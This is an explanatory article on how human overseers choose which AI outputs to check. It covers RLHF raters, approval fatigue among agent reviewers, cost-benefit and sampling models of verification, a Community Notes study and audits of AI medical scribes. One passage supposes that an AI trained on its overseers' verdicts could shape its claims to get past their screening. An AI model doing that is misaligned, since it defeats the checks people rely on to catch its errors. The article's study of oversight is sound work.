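# How human overseers decide which AI outputs to verify and which to accept

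## What an overseer decides when an AI output arrives

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch what an AI system produces and step in when something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity that reduces how often the system causes harm and how severe that harm is. Regulators rely heavily on it, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. AI systems produce text, code and actions faster than anyone can check them, so the overseer examines some outputs and accepts the rest unchecked. The value of this oversight depends a good deal on which outputs the overseer chooses to examine.

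An overseer, in the broad sense, is anyone who decides whether to accept an AI output. This covers three different roles: the rater whose verdict trains a model, the user who acts on an answer, and the reviewer who approves an agent's work.

### Who the overseers are, and what they stand to lose

Raters compare or score a model's responses for its developer, and they usually work fast. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators judged 100 items in each of two datasets, with a median time of 47 or 48 seconds per judgement. Raters get more time for expert work, but it is still limited. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of AI-written legal work, asked raters to stay under 20 minutes per evaluation even if they felt they needed more, and some of the tasks came with documents of over 100 pages. Approving a wrong answer has almost no consequences for the rater, but it harms later users because training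 pushes the model towards more answers of the same kind.

The standard method for that training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on curated pairs of prompts and responses. Raters then compare responses to the same prompt, and the developers use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score how much raters would like any given response. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. No stage independently checks whether responses are true, so if raters can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, their comparisons carry no information about which is right. Some newer methods replace the rater with an AI judge or an external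 test, but many systems keep some human supervision to anchor quality, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

Users bear the loss more directly. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, studied the AI rules of the New York courts. Where a judge has adopted the state's model rule, anyone who signs an AI-assisted filing certifies that they reviewed it carefully, and they may be sanctioned if they did not. One database of legal cases with AI fabrications held more than 2,200 incidents.

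In medicine, accepting a wrong AI answer can do more harm than rejecting a correct one. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes this point about community health workers, who can fall back on training, peers and supervisors if they reject a correct answer but may give the wrong dose if they act on a wrong one. This argument applies only when the person has a decent alternative to the AI. Williams notes that the model is the only help available to many people who go to court without a lawyer, so rejecting a correct answer can harm them too.

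The reviewer approves the work of an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps with software tools and little human direction. A mistaken approval can let the agent delete a file, leak private data or make an unauthorised payment, and some of these can't be undone. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the reviewer is often also the user, who wants the task finished and has to keep clicking through requests for permission. They call the result approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Developers may also use these approvals as training signals, in which case the tired reviewer is also acting as a rater without having agreed to.

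The reviewer often doesn't bear the whole loss from an AI error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to check the result. In its illustrative example, a failure carries a loss of 6 for the worker and 12 for the institution. These figures are assumptions, but the gap is realistic enough, and a worker who checks as much as makes sense for them personally can still check too little for the employer.

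### One output, many claims

An overseer who accepts or rejects an AI output is usually judging several claims at once, some of which can be right while others are wrong. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes a tool that extracts the verifiable claims from long AI-written texts. GPT-4, a leading model of the time, produced about two such claims per sentence in biographies and almost none in fiction. At that rate, a 30-sentence biography would give an overseer about 60 claims to check.

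Three annotators also judged 320 extracted claims against web search results. They found 55% supported, under 3% contradicted and the remaining 42% inconclusive. The models are old and the annotators saw only search results, so these figures are not a fair error rate for AI today. The large inconclusive share matters most for oversight, since looking something up often leaves a person without a verdict.

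For each claim, an overseer has four options: check it, accept it, reject it, or withhold. Withholding means neither accepting nor rejecting the claim, or giving it no credit until someone has checked it. A check normally leads to one of the other three options, but people can also accept, reject or withhold without checking. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) defines a check by the attempt, not the result, so an overseer who tries to test the evidence and gets it wrong has still checked, while copying the assistant's correct verdict doesn't count as a check.

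Trattner gives the example of a claim that a sports drink improves performance in adults who don't exercise regularly. The reader should accept the claim if a randomised trial in such adults found an improvement, and reject it if the trial found that they did worse. If the only trial was in trained athletes, the evidence doesn't bear on the claim and the reader should withhold judgment.

Some overseers cannot withhold judgment. *JudgmentBench* gave raters no option to declare a tie and told them to go with a slight preference even if it felt like a coin toss. In the data, these verdicts look the same as any others.

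Williams separates errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a missing controlling precedent. Checking the claims in a draft won't reveal an omission, because nothing in the draft indicates what is missing. The overseer can find it only by redoing the work.

### A report of 40 claims

Suppose a city replaces its diesel buses, and over the next two years emergency admissions for asthma fall. The health department asks an AI system why and gets a report containing 40 claims.

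| Claims | Difficulty of checking | Typical claim | What a check involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Cheap | A published study found a certain effect of diesel exhaust | Look up the citation |
| 15 | Moderate | Admissions fell by a certain percentage after adjusting for age | Rerun the calculation |
| 5 | Hard | No other explanation fits the data | Think of the rivals and test them |

The conclusion depends on the five hard claims. If a mild winter or a change in how hospitals record asthma explains the fall, the buses may have had little to do with it, even though all 20 citations could still be accurate. These five claims also resemble Williams's omissions, because an official who doubts them has to think of the explanation that the report left out. They may look no different in the text from the other 35.

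### Checkability, and the chance of catching an error

Checkability is how easily and reliably a given overseer can find out whether a claim is true. It depends on how much time, money or effort a check takes, and on the detection probability, which is the chance that a check exposes an existing error.

Huang and colleagues give the second quantity a simple form. If *s* is the effort that a worker puts into checking, on a scale from 0 to 1, the probability of detecting an error is

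φ(*s*) = 1 − e^(−α*s*)

where α stands for how good the worker is at verification. With no effort the probability is zero, and each further bit of effort adds less than the one before. Meanwhile the model makes each further bit of effort cost more, on the reasoning that people catch the glaring errors first and then have to move on to recomputing things or consulting an expert.

In the model, α is a property of the worker, but it seems reasonable to let it vary with the claim as well. Suppose α is 2 for a citation and 0.2 for a judgement such as "no other explanation fits" (both numbers are made up). Full effort then catches a wrong citation 86% of the time and a wrong judgement 18% of the time. Half the effort catches them 63% and 10% of the time.

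An outsider can usually measure only the error-catch rate, the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the human recognizes as wrong. This rate depends on both how well the human checks and which outputs they choose to check. Suppose an official checks only the 20 easiest claims to verify in a 40-claim report, catches nine in ten of the errors among them, and accepts the rest of the report. If errors are spread evenly over the report, the error-catch rate will be 45%. If most of the errors are in the harder claims, the rate will be far lower, even though the official checks just as well.

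In *EduPanel* (2026), experts verified an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors. They caught larger errors more often, finding 55% of those that were four points off compared with 29% of those that were two points off. They also objected to 10% of the correct outputs. The catch rate has to be read alongside this figure, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

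Even when experts noticed an error, they didn't reliably act on it. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, only slightly more than the 17% they revised where it was right. The catch rate therefore also depends on whether one counts noticing an error or changing a decision.

Source trust is the reliability that an overseer attributes to the AI system before looking at a particular output. It is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish the two in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* because a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives a common definition of overreliance that also includes delegating a task that should have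 stayed with a person. Withholding judgement is neither overreliance nor underreliance, although withholding it on a true claim still takes time.

Most of the measurements behind these terms come from novices, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The results may not apply to experts such as radiologists or senior engineers.

### Uncheckable, or just too expensive today

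Some claims cannot be checked, even in principle. For example, one AI-written text in Song and colleagues' study compared the plant pigment betacyanin to a superhero cape, a comparison that no research could confirm or refute. Other claims are too vague to test, or concern events that left no evidence.

Far more often, someone could check the claim, but this overseer can't right now. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists what makes checking harder where resources are scarce: patchy connections, expensive mobile data, paywalled journals and few local reference works. An official with a library login can easily check the 20 citations in the asthma report, but several may be out of reach for a community organiser working from a phone. Checking also takes knowledge, and among the users in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), failure to verify seemed to come mostly from a lack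 of expertise in the subject.

The distinction matters because better tools, more time or a different person can make a difficult check easier, but none of them helps with the superhero cape. The five hard claims in the asthma report belong with the difficult checks, because an epidemiologist with the hospital records and a few weeks could probably settle most of them.

Scalable oversight is the field that develops methods for supervising AI on work that people can't readily judge unaided. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives the example of a model writing code for judges who can't tell from reading it whether it will run. The methods aim to reduce a hard judgement to easier ones that people can get right. A second AI model might assist the judge, or two strong models might argue opposite sides while the judge decides who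 won. AISI assumes throughout that someone could in theory know the quality of the output, even if nobody can see it immediately, so its agenda covers claims that are hard to check but not unknowable.

### Whether people give each choice the time it deserves

Part of the same agenda covers systematic human error, which doesn't average out over many raters because people share biases, blind spots and limited attention. The agenda belongs to the Alignment Project, a funding programme that began in July 2025 and had £27 million behind it by the time of its first 60 grants, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One item on the agenda is whether raters would do better with more time per judgement, given that they would then produce fewer judgements, and whether they can learn how much time to spend on each one.

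As a general rule, questions of medium difficulty probably deserve more time than the hardest ones. In *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making*, Masís, Chapman and colleagues (2023) explain why with a quiz that pays for every correct answer. Thinking is worthwhile on a subject you know, but it barely improves your odds on one you know nothing about, so it is better to guess quickly and move on. Very easy questions also need little time.

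Learning complicates this. The rats in the experiments started out slower than was best by the quiz logic and lost reward early on, but the theory and further tests suggest that going slowly helped them learn faster and earn more in total. A new rater who lingers over hard items may likewise get less done at first but learn faster.

People don't seem to follow the rule by instinct. *Irrational time allocation in decision-making* (Oud et al., 2016) found that subjects spent too long on choices where the options differed little in reward, and that they did better when cut off. Evidence from AI outputs is more limited. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where people corrected annotations suggested by an AI, total time had essentially no correlation with accuracy. In a regression that grouped annotators by time, the slower ones were more accurate, but they also changed more annotations that had been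 right.

The quiz is an imperfect model of oversight. A quiz-taker who guesses wrong loses only a point, while an official who accepts a false "no other explanation fits" may spend next year's budget on buses. The official can also withhold judgment, which the quiz-taker can't. Moving quickly past a hard claim looks defensible if the quick verdict is "unsettled", but much less so if it is "fine". AISI asks, "Do humans do this when judging AI outputs?" That empirical question doesn't have a good answer yet.

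## When a check is worth its cost

We can only say that an overseer checks hard claims too little if we know how much checking would be right. Someone who skips a check may be careless, or may have noticed that it takes more effort than it could save. The usual way to tell which is to compare the expected values of checking and not checking, weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

### Accept, check or withhold

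Take a single claim that has a chance *p* of being wrong. Accepting it brings a benefit *B* if it is true and a loss *L* if it is false. A check costs *c* and exposes an existing error with detection probability *d*. Assume for now that checks raise no false alarms, so that every true claim passes. The options are then worth:

- accept unchecked: (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*
- withhold: 0
- check, and accept if the claim passes: (1 − *p*)*B* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L* − *c*

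Here are two made-up claims, both with *B* = 200 and *L* = 1,000.

| | Cheap claim | Hard claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being wrong (*p*) | 5% | 20% |
| Detection probability (*d*) | 95% | 40% |
| Checking cost (*c*) | 2 | 800 |
| Value of accepting unchecked | 140 | −40 |
| Value of checking | **185.5** | −760 |
| Value of withholding | 0 | **0** |

The official should look up a citation in the asthma report, because it is easy to check. The official shouldn't spend weeks testing rival explanations to check the claim that "no other explanation fits the data", but shouldn't believe the claim either. A study that records only whether people checked would miss cases where someone was right to skip a hard check but wrong to accept the claim.

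The value of a check depends on what the overseer would do without it. The official would otherwise accept the citation, so looking it up is worth the loss it can be expected to prevent, *pdL*, or 47.5. The official would otherwise withhold judgment on the hard claim, so the purpose of checking it is to make acceptance safe enough, which is worth only 40 here. Even a perfect check of this claim would be worth only 160, so better detection alone could never justify a cost of 800.

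*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) derives the same limit for AI agents deciding whether to act on stored information. If a check costs at least (1 − *p*) times what the agent gives up by abstaining, it can't beat abstaining, however bad a mistake would be. A large *L* is a reason not to accept a doubtful claim unchecked, but abstaining already avoids that loss, so an expensive check is worthwhile only if *B* is large as well. If the report were going to decide a much bigger bus budget, so that *B* and *L* were both more than 20 times larger, the official should do the hard check.

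According to *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a stronger check is worth using over a weaker one if its extra cost is no more than the loss from a missed error times the chance of an error times the gain in detection. For the citation, raising detection from 95% to 99% is worth 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 2, so the official should accept an extra cost of at most 2. The checks in that model catch only errors inherited from earlier steps of an AI agent's work, so even a perfect check does little when most of the errors are new.

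Real checks raise false alarms. The experts in *EduPanel* objected to 10% of the AI's correct outputs. At that rate, the value of checking the citation falls from 185.5 to 166.5, which is still better than accepting it unchecked. False alarms add up when a report has to pass many checks. If they were independent, a flawless report would pass eight such checks only 43% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats this as a limit on how long a review should be, because more checks make it harder for both false and true claims to be accepted.

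Withholding can also cost money. If waiting costs the official more than 40, accepting the hard claim becomes the least bad option, even though it loses money on average. Someone who has to file a court document tomorrow and has no lawyer to ask may be in this position.

### Whose losses count

So far, the person doing the check has also borne the whole loss from an error, but a reviewer at work often bears only part of it. Looking up the citation costs 2 and reduces the reviewer's expected loss by 4.75% of their potential loss, so it is worthwhile only for someone who would lose more than about 42. An employee who would bear 30 of the 1,000 loss is better off skipping the check, unless an audit or a penalty changes the calculation. The employer, who would bear the other 970, would gain about 46 on average if the employee did the check.

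In Huang and colleagues' model, a small difference in a worker's ability to verify can determine whether the worker does the task by hand, delegates it and checks the result, or delegates it and neglects to check. A more capable AI can make the final work worse, because people who are poor at checking delegate more. These effects can occur even when workers are unbiased and judge the AI correctly.

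Data from a single clinician who diagnosed 38 patient cases illustrate how to fit the model. The clinician fully matched the expert labels in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone fully matched them in 14. Working with the AI cut the clinician's average time by about a third. A difference of two cases is too small to support a conclusion about the clinician, but the pattern fits the model's prediction that someone who gains little from checking will work faster and slightly less accurately.

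*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) proposes that people weigh effort against benefit in roughly this way when they decide whether to engage with a task or go along with the AI. This could explain why giving people the AI's explanation has often failed to reduce overreliance. If working through the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, it doesn't make checking any easier. On this account, people sometimes accept an AI's output because checking it takes too much effort, even though they appear to trust it too much.

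### How long to spend on a check

Most checks can be longer or shorter. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who reads through an AI draft looking for an error. If an error is there, finding it takes *T* minutes on average, and the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*T*). This is the same curve of diminishing returns that Huang and colleagues use. Let *D* be the damage from an error that slips through, in minutes of later work, minus the time it would have taken to fix it at once. The best checking time is then

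*V* = *T* × ln(*pD*/*T*)

or zero if *pD* is smaller than *T*. In Lijo's example *T* is 5 and *D* is 590, so checking pays only if more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. At an error rate of 10% the worker should check for about 12 minutes, and at 1% for less than one.

As long as the AI's error rate is above 0.85%, however far above, a worker who checks each draft for the best length of time lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts. A better AI therefore saves the worker time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until its error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point checking is no longer worthwhile. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85% requires checking 352 drafts in a row without an error.

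Underestimating *p* does more harm than overestimating it. A worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the damage is counted, provided the true error rate is above 8.5%. A worker who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only 7 minutes. Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures each. When its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it had the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The reviewer was given explicit costs, so the experiment is weak evidence about people.

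The formula also gives the best checking time for errors that are harder to find. In the following table, the error rate stays at 10% and *D* stays at 590, and only *T* changes.

| Average time to find an error (minutes) | Best checking time (minutes) | Chance of catching an error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 92% |
| 20 | 22 | 66% |
| 40 | 16 | 32% |
| 60 | 0 | 0% |

The most time should go to cases of medium difficulty, as in the quiz that Masís and colleagues describe. The worker in the last row passes the draft on unchecked, at an expected loss of 60 minutes, because the model doesn't include the option of withholding it. Anyone who can withhold the draft should do so unless it is worth at least 60 minutes.

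*Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2024) proves a similar result for a person who chooses between two options by gathering noisy evidence, at a constant cost per unit of time. A problem is harder if the evidence contains more noise relative to signal. As problems get harder, the person's accuracy always falls, but the time they should spend first rises and then falls. If an easy problem becomes a little harder, the person needs more time to become sure. Past some point, each extra minute adds so little information that it's better to decide while still unsure.

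Gonçalves (2026) makes clear in a later version of the paper that this holds only if people can see in advance how hard a problem is and adjust to it. Someone who demands the same amount of evidence every time will take longer on harder problems, which might be why the subjects of Oud and colleagues took longer over choices between nearly equal options. More able people should also be faster on simple problems and slower on complex ones. A manager therefore can't tell who is checking well just from how long they take.

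In *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer, 2016), participants watched a canoe drift back and forth on a screen and guessed which side it would end up on. They had one minute per block to make as many guesses as they liked. In one experiment, a cue showed whether the next trial would be easy or hard, and the best strategy was to guess early on the hard ones. Several participants never learned this. However, the hard trials also carried smaller rewards and penalties, whereas the hard claims in the asthma report matter most.

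A second experiment left out the cues. The best strategy was then to start every trial with the same standard of evidence and lower it as time passed, since a long trial was probably a hard one. Participants instead seemed to judge the difficulty first and set their standard to match. That approach could work poorly with AI text, where a hard claim may look no different from an easy one.

Another way to handle a task of unknown difficulty is to try it and stop if there is no progress. Masís and colleagues gave trained rats new images that were invisible or nearly so, which left the rats nothing to learn. The rats slowed down for the first half of the first session, then sped up until they were responding faster than they had to familiar images. A human checker could reasonably make a real attempt to verify an unfamiliar kind of claim, then mark it as unsettled if the attempt is inconclusive.

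### Skimming before checking

An overseer can also skim everything and check only what looks suspicious. Suppose a report contains many claims with the same *B* and *L* as before, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, and a full check costs 60 and catches 90% of errors. Accepting everything is worth 140 per claim, and checking everything is worth 125. Now suppose skimming costs 2 per claim and flags a fifth of the claims, which contain 60% of the errors. The flagged claims have a 15% chance of being wrong, so they are worth checking. The others have a 2.5% chance, so the overseer can accept them. This policy is worth 153 per claim, more than accepting everything or checking everything.

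The overseer needs a way to estimate the 60%. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) studies a version of this problem in which an AI scores items and people label some of them at greater cost. Its main analysis assumes that the AI's accuracy is known, but in practice someone usually has to estimate it from items that a human has also verified. An overseer who fully checks only the flagged claims won't find out how many errors the skim missed.

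You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, works out how much a weak screen can help in a model called attention-constrained inference. An overseer skims *K* items and can fully verify only *b* of them, and verification teaches them something useful for only a fraction *h* of the items. If the overseer picks at random, a fraction *h* of the checks will be useful. With screening, this fraction can rise to at most

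*h* + 0.59 × √(*JK*/*b*)

where *J* measures, in bits, how much the skim reveals about whether an item is worth verifying. Say the overseer skims 1,000 claims and verifies 50, and 2% are worth verifying. Random choice would find one of these on average. A screen with *J* = 0.001, which is less than 1% of the information a perfect screen would provide, might find up to five.

This is an upper bound, and because of the square root, doubling the gain from screening requires skimming four times as many claims per check. Real screens may do worse. If suspicion scores follow a bell curve, skimming more claims soon adds very little, because few of the extra claims stand out. The model also requires that claims be independent and that nobody shape them to get past the screen. The second condition may not hold when the claims come from an AI system trained on its overseers' verdicts.

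### What a partial check proves

Suppose two of the asthma report's 40 claims are false, and the official checks 8 claims at random. The chance that the first false claim is outside the sample is 32/40. If it is, the chance that the second is outside too is 31/39. The official therefore misses both, and finds nothing wrong, with probability (32 × 31)/(40 × 39), or about 64%. If the report had 100 claims, with two of them still false, eight checks would miss both about 85% of the time.

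In general, if *f* of a report's *n* claims are false and the overseer checks *b* at random, the chance of missing all the false ones is

C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*)

where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims out of *n*.

Suppose 20% of these reports are unreliable, meaning that they contain two false claims, and the rest contain none. Out of 1,000 such reports with 40 claims each, all 800 reliable ones pass the check, and so do about 127 of the 200 unreliable ones. A report that passes therefore still has a 127/927 chance, or about 14%, of being unreliable. For reports with 100 claims, the chance is about 17.5%, barely lower than the 20% before the check.

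A small difference like this can change the decision. If *B* = 200 and *L* = 1,000 for the report as a whole, accepting it is better than withholding it only if the chance that it is unreliable is below *B*/(*B* + *L*), or 16.7%. Eight clean checks are enough to accept the 40-claim report, but the 100-claim report would need 11.

*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) uses the same formulas in its model of bounded verification. It uses the term "predictive value of pass" for the chance that a report is reliable once it has passed. The paper also calculates how many claims a reviewer has to check to reach a given level of confidence. If a report is as likely to be reliable as not, and an unreliable one contains two false claims, a reviewer who wants to be 90% sure has to check 7 claims out of 10, or 53 out of 80.

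The model was tested on collections of claims from a fact-checking dataset, with true claims added around two false ones. With five checks per collection, unreliable collections passed 22% of the time when they had 10 claims and 88% when they had 80. The predictive value of a pass fell from 82% to 53%, hardly better than a coin toss. Lengthening an AI report can therefore make it more likely to pass and make the pass less informative. The effect was much weaker when the number of errors grew with the length: the predictive value fell only from 82% to 76%. The simulated reviewer chose claims at random and never made a mistake, so these results mostly confirm the arithmetic.

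Those two assumptions matter a lot. If checking a false claim reveals the error only 40% of the time, eight random checks of a 40-claim report miss both errors about 85% of the time, the same rate as eight perfect checks of a 100-claim report. The model also gives every claim equal weight and assumes the number of false claims in an unreliable report is known. Bańka and Chudziak note that claims in real reports may differ in importance and that errors may be correlated.

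Choosing claims at random is probably the hardest assumption to meet, because people are tempted to check the easy ones. Suppose the official looks up eight of the 20 citations, and unreliable reports always have their two errors among the five hard claims. The official will miss both errors every time, so after eight checks that find no errors, the chance that the report is unreliable is still 20%.

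## Whether harder-to-check claims get less checking

The official who looks up eight citations and ignores the five hard claims is hypothetical, and real overseers may be more careful. The most direct test of whether people avoid hard checks comes from social media, where volunteers decide which corrections the public sees.

### Hard claims on Community Notes

Community Notes is the system that X, formerly Twitter, uses to correct misleading posts. Contributors can propose a note that adds context to a post, and other contributors rate whether the note is helpful. X shows the note to the public only if it gets good ratings from people across the political spectrum. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) tested whether posts with harder-to-check claims are less likely to get a public note.

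They collected 2,250 vaccine posts from January 2024 to June 2025, each with at least one proposed note calling it misleading. They recruited 382 Americans through a survey platform to rate the posts. Each post went to two of them, who did not see its notes and scored from 1 to 5 how believable the claim was and how difficult it would be to fact-check.

Only 6.9% of the posts had a public note. The rate was 9.3% for posts whose claim a participant had scored as very easy to check and 5.0% for those scored as very difficult. Each step up the difficulty scale was associated with 19% lower odds of a public note (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91), after adjusting for the post's likes and reposts and the author's followers.

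Participants also found the hard claims more believable. The average believability score was 1.7 for the easiest claims and 2.8 for the hardest. The following table shows how often posts got a public note, by combination of the two scores. "Hard" and "believable" mean a score of 3 or more, and "easy" and "not believable" mean a score of 1.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Not believable | 9.4% | 5.9% |
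| Believable | 8.3% | 4.6% |

Believable claims that were hard to check did worst, and they were the largest group, at 27% of all judgements. There was no sign that the combination had an effect beyond the separate effects of believability and difficulty. Once the analysis accounted for difficulty, believability no longer had a clear effect of its own.

### Whether effort explains the gap

Posts that were harder to check attracted as many proposed notes as easier ones, but fewer people rated those notes. The leading note on a post had 69 ratings on average, with about 6.5 fewer for each step up in difficulty. Wack and colleagues conclude that volunteers write notes on hard claims but don't make the effort to evaluate those notes.

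Every post in the sample already had at least one proposed note, so the data can't show whether people write notes on hard claims as readily as on easy ones. The study leaves out misleading posts that nobody wrote a note on, perhaps because it looked like too much work. The true effect of difficulty could therefore be larger than the measured one.

Each step in difficulty went with a fall of about 14% of the average number of helpful ratings, but only about 4% for unhelpful ones. If people were just skipping hard notes, both should fall by about the same proportion, so notes on hard claims seem to have persuaded fewer of the people who rated them. Raters more often marked these notes as missing key points, but were no more likely to call them incorrect or biased. The notes contained slightly fewer links. Causation may also run partly the other way, since more people see a note once it is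 public and some of them may then rate it.

Another possibility is that hard claims are more often true, in which case volunteers were right not to endorse a correction. To test this, Wack and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fact-check every post with web search, and passed uncertain cases to the newer GPT-5. The models judged 18% of the easy posts, 15% of the medium ones and 21% of the hard ones to be true. The three-point difference between easy and hard posts is far too small to explain why hard claims got public notes about half as often. However, the models were less confident about the harder posts, so this check is probably least reliable for hard claims.

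The measure of difficulty is very noisy. Two people who scored the same post barely agreed, with an intraclass correlation of 0.075, so only about 7.5% of the variation in individual scores reflected differences between posts. Averaging two scores raises that to about 14%. Random noise like this usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is, and the estimate did get stronger when the analysis used each post's average score (an odds ratio of 0.75), and also when it compared only posts scored by the same participant. Noise is therefore unlikely to have created the result, but it makes it harder to say what "difficult" meant to the participants.

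The AI fact-checker took longer on posts that participants scored as harder, at 77 seconds for the hardest group and 66 for the easiest, which suggests that the scores reflected a real difference in difficulty. The harder posts contained more claims on average, which could account for around half of the gap. Participants were also scoring the claim itself, whereas a Community Notes rater judges a note about the claim, and a good note with a clear source can make a hard claim easy to assess.

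The study is observational, and hard-to-check claims may differ from easy ones in other ways that affect their notes. I still expect effort to be part of the explanation, but the data don't support calling it "laziness".

Raters get no reward for taking on a hard note, and thousands of others could rate it instead, so each volunteer does all the work of a check but suffers almost none of the harm from skipping it. Someone who can't tell whether a note is right may also be sensible to leave it alone. But when too few people rate a note, the misleading post stays up without a correction.

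### From volunteers to AI overseers

Paid raters, unlike volunteers, usually can't skip items. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), for example, participants were paid by the hour to judge AI-written sentences and had to rate the accuracy of each one on a scale. A rater can still save effort on a hard sentence by guessing, but the guess is recorded as a normal verdict, whereas a note skipped on Community Notes shows up as a missing rating.

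Requiring people to answer may also help. Wack and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which groups of as few as 12 laypeople judged a fixed set of news headlines about as accurately as professional fact-checkers. Community Notes can't draw on that accuracy if people skip the hard cases. Wack and colleagues don't test whether paid raters spend too little effort on hard AI claims, or whether their accuracy falls more than the difficulty alone would explain.

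Users and reviewers have more in common with the volunteers, since they mostly choose which claims to examine. They also have more to lose from a mistake, which should make them more willing to do a hard check. But people care about vaccines, and Wack and colleagues chose the topic partly because they expected raters to be unusually motivated. The penalty could be larger for a dull quarterly report, but nobody can tell from vaccine posts alone.

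### A similar pattern among AI checkers

Automated checkers, like people, can let hard cases through. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note for a clinician to sign. The scribes produced 565 notes from 142 recorded or scripted consultations. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and 5,898 of those it found seemed important enough to examine further.

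Two AI models from different companies then reviewed each candidate, and a third settled disagreements. They were told to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to, or when in doubt. They confirmed 618 candidates, or about 10%, but the rate depended heavily on the type of error.

| Type of possible error | Candidates | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measured value | 115 | 32.2% |
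| Fabricated content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 20.7% |
| Something missing from the note | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plans or possibilities written as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

A model can determine whether a dose is wrong by comparing the note with the transcript, but deciding whether something is missing requires judging what the note should have contained. Types of error that are rarely confirmed can still be serious. In one case, a scribe recorded a heart tracing as done that day when the patient still had to arrange it with reception.

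Effort might explain the pattern for volunteers, but it can't for these models, which didn't skip anything. The instruction to reject when in doubt seems to matter much more. Fox and colleagues had one of the models review a sample of 1,295 candidates again under a lenient instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share it confirmed rose from 9% to 79%. The highest confirmation rate for any type of error was 11 times the lowest under the strict panel, but only 1.5 times the lowest under the lenient instruction. The types stayed in broadly the same order, but the confirmation rate for text under the wrong heading rose from 4% to 88%.

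The strict panel may have been right to reject many of these candidates. The first model could have proposed more false alarms in the categories that need judgement, and some real omissions don't matter. Among candidates the panel considered highly important, it confirmed omissions about as often as errors overall (15.3% versus 15.7%). A separate AI audit of 40 rejected omissions classified the missing fact as unimportant or not needed in that kind of note in about two thirds of cases, and as present elsewhere in the note in another quarter.

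Clinicians were more willing than the panel to accept candidates as real errors. A physician on the research team judged nine candidates without knowing that the panel had rejected them, and considered all nine real errors. An independent clinician said the same of four other rejected candidates. The panel had rated all 13 as important, so they aren't typical rejections. The physician also accepted 20 of 21 confirmed errors and the independent clinician accepted 12 of 12, so it's unclear whether they were assessing the errors or mostly agreeing with whatever they were shown.

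The census doesn't measure what clinicians catch when they sign a note, but it shows a second way that hard errors can get through. A checker can look at every case and still let these errors through if required to prove them. Replacing a tired reviewer with an AI model doesn't remove that problem, and a strict instruction can make it worse.

### When researchers check AI answers

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers decide whether to check AI answers in their own work. Each participant spent 30 minutes thinking aloud while doing a task they had already planned to do with an AI tool, such as finding literature or summarising a paper. They didn't know until afterwards that the study was about verification.

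Participants weighed the effort of a check against its value, much as the cost-benefit models assume. One participant noticed that the AI had named the wrong version of a model but let it pass because the difference didn't matter for the task. The same participant went back to the source to check where a dataset came from, which was the main thing they wanted to know. In all, six participants reported accepting something inaccurate without checking further.

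Familiarity seemed to make checking more likely. When participants asked for a summary of a paper they knew, they often went back to the text if a detail clashed with their memory. They often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking. This is worrying because someone who doesn't know a paper is least likely to notice an error by reading the summary. Not everyone behaved this way, though, and two participants said that an unfamiliar topic called for more care.

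Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for work such as a thesis or an article. This can save effort, since people never use much of what they read. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the later check may never happen, or may come after the person has built other ideas on the claim.

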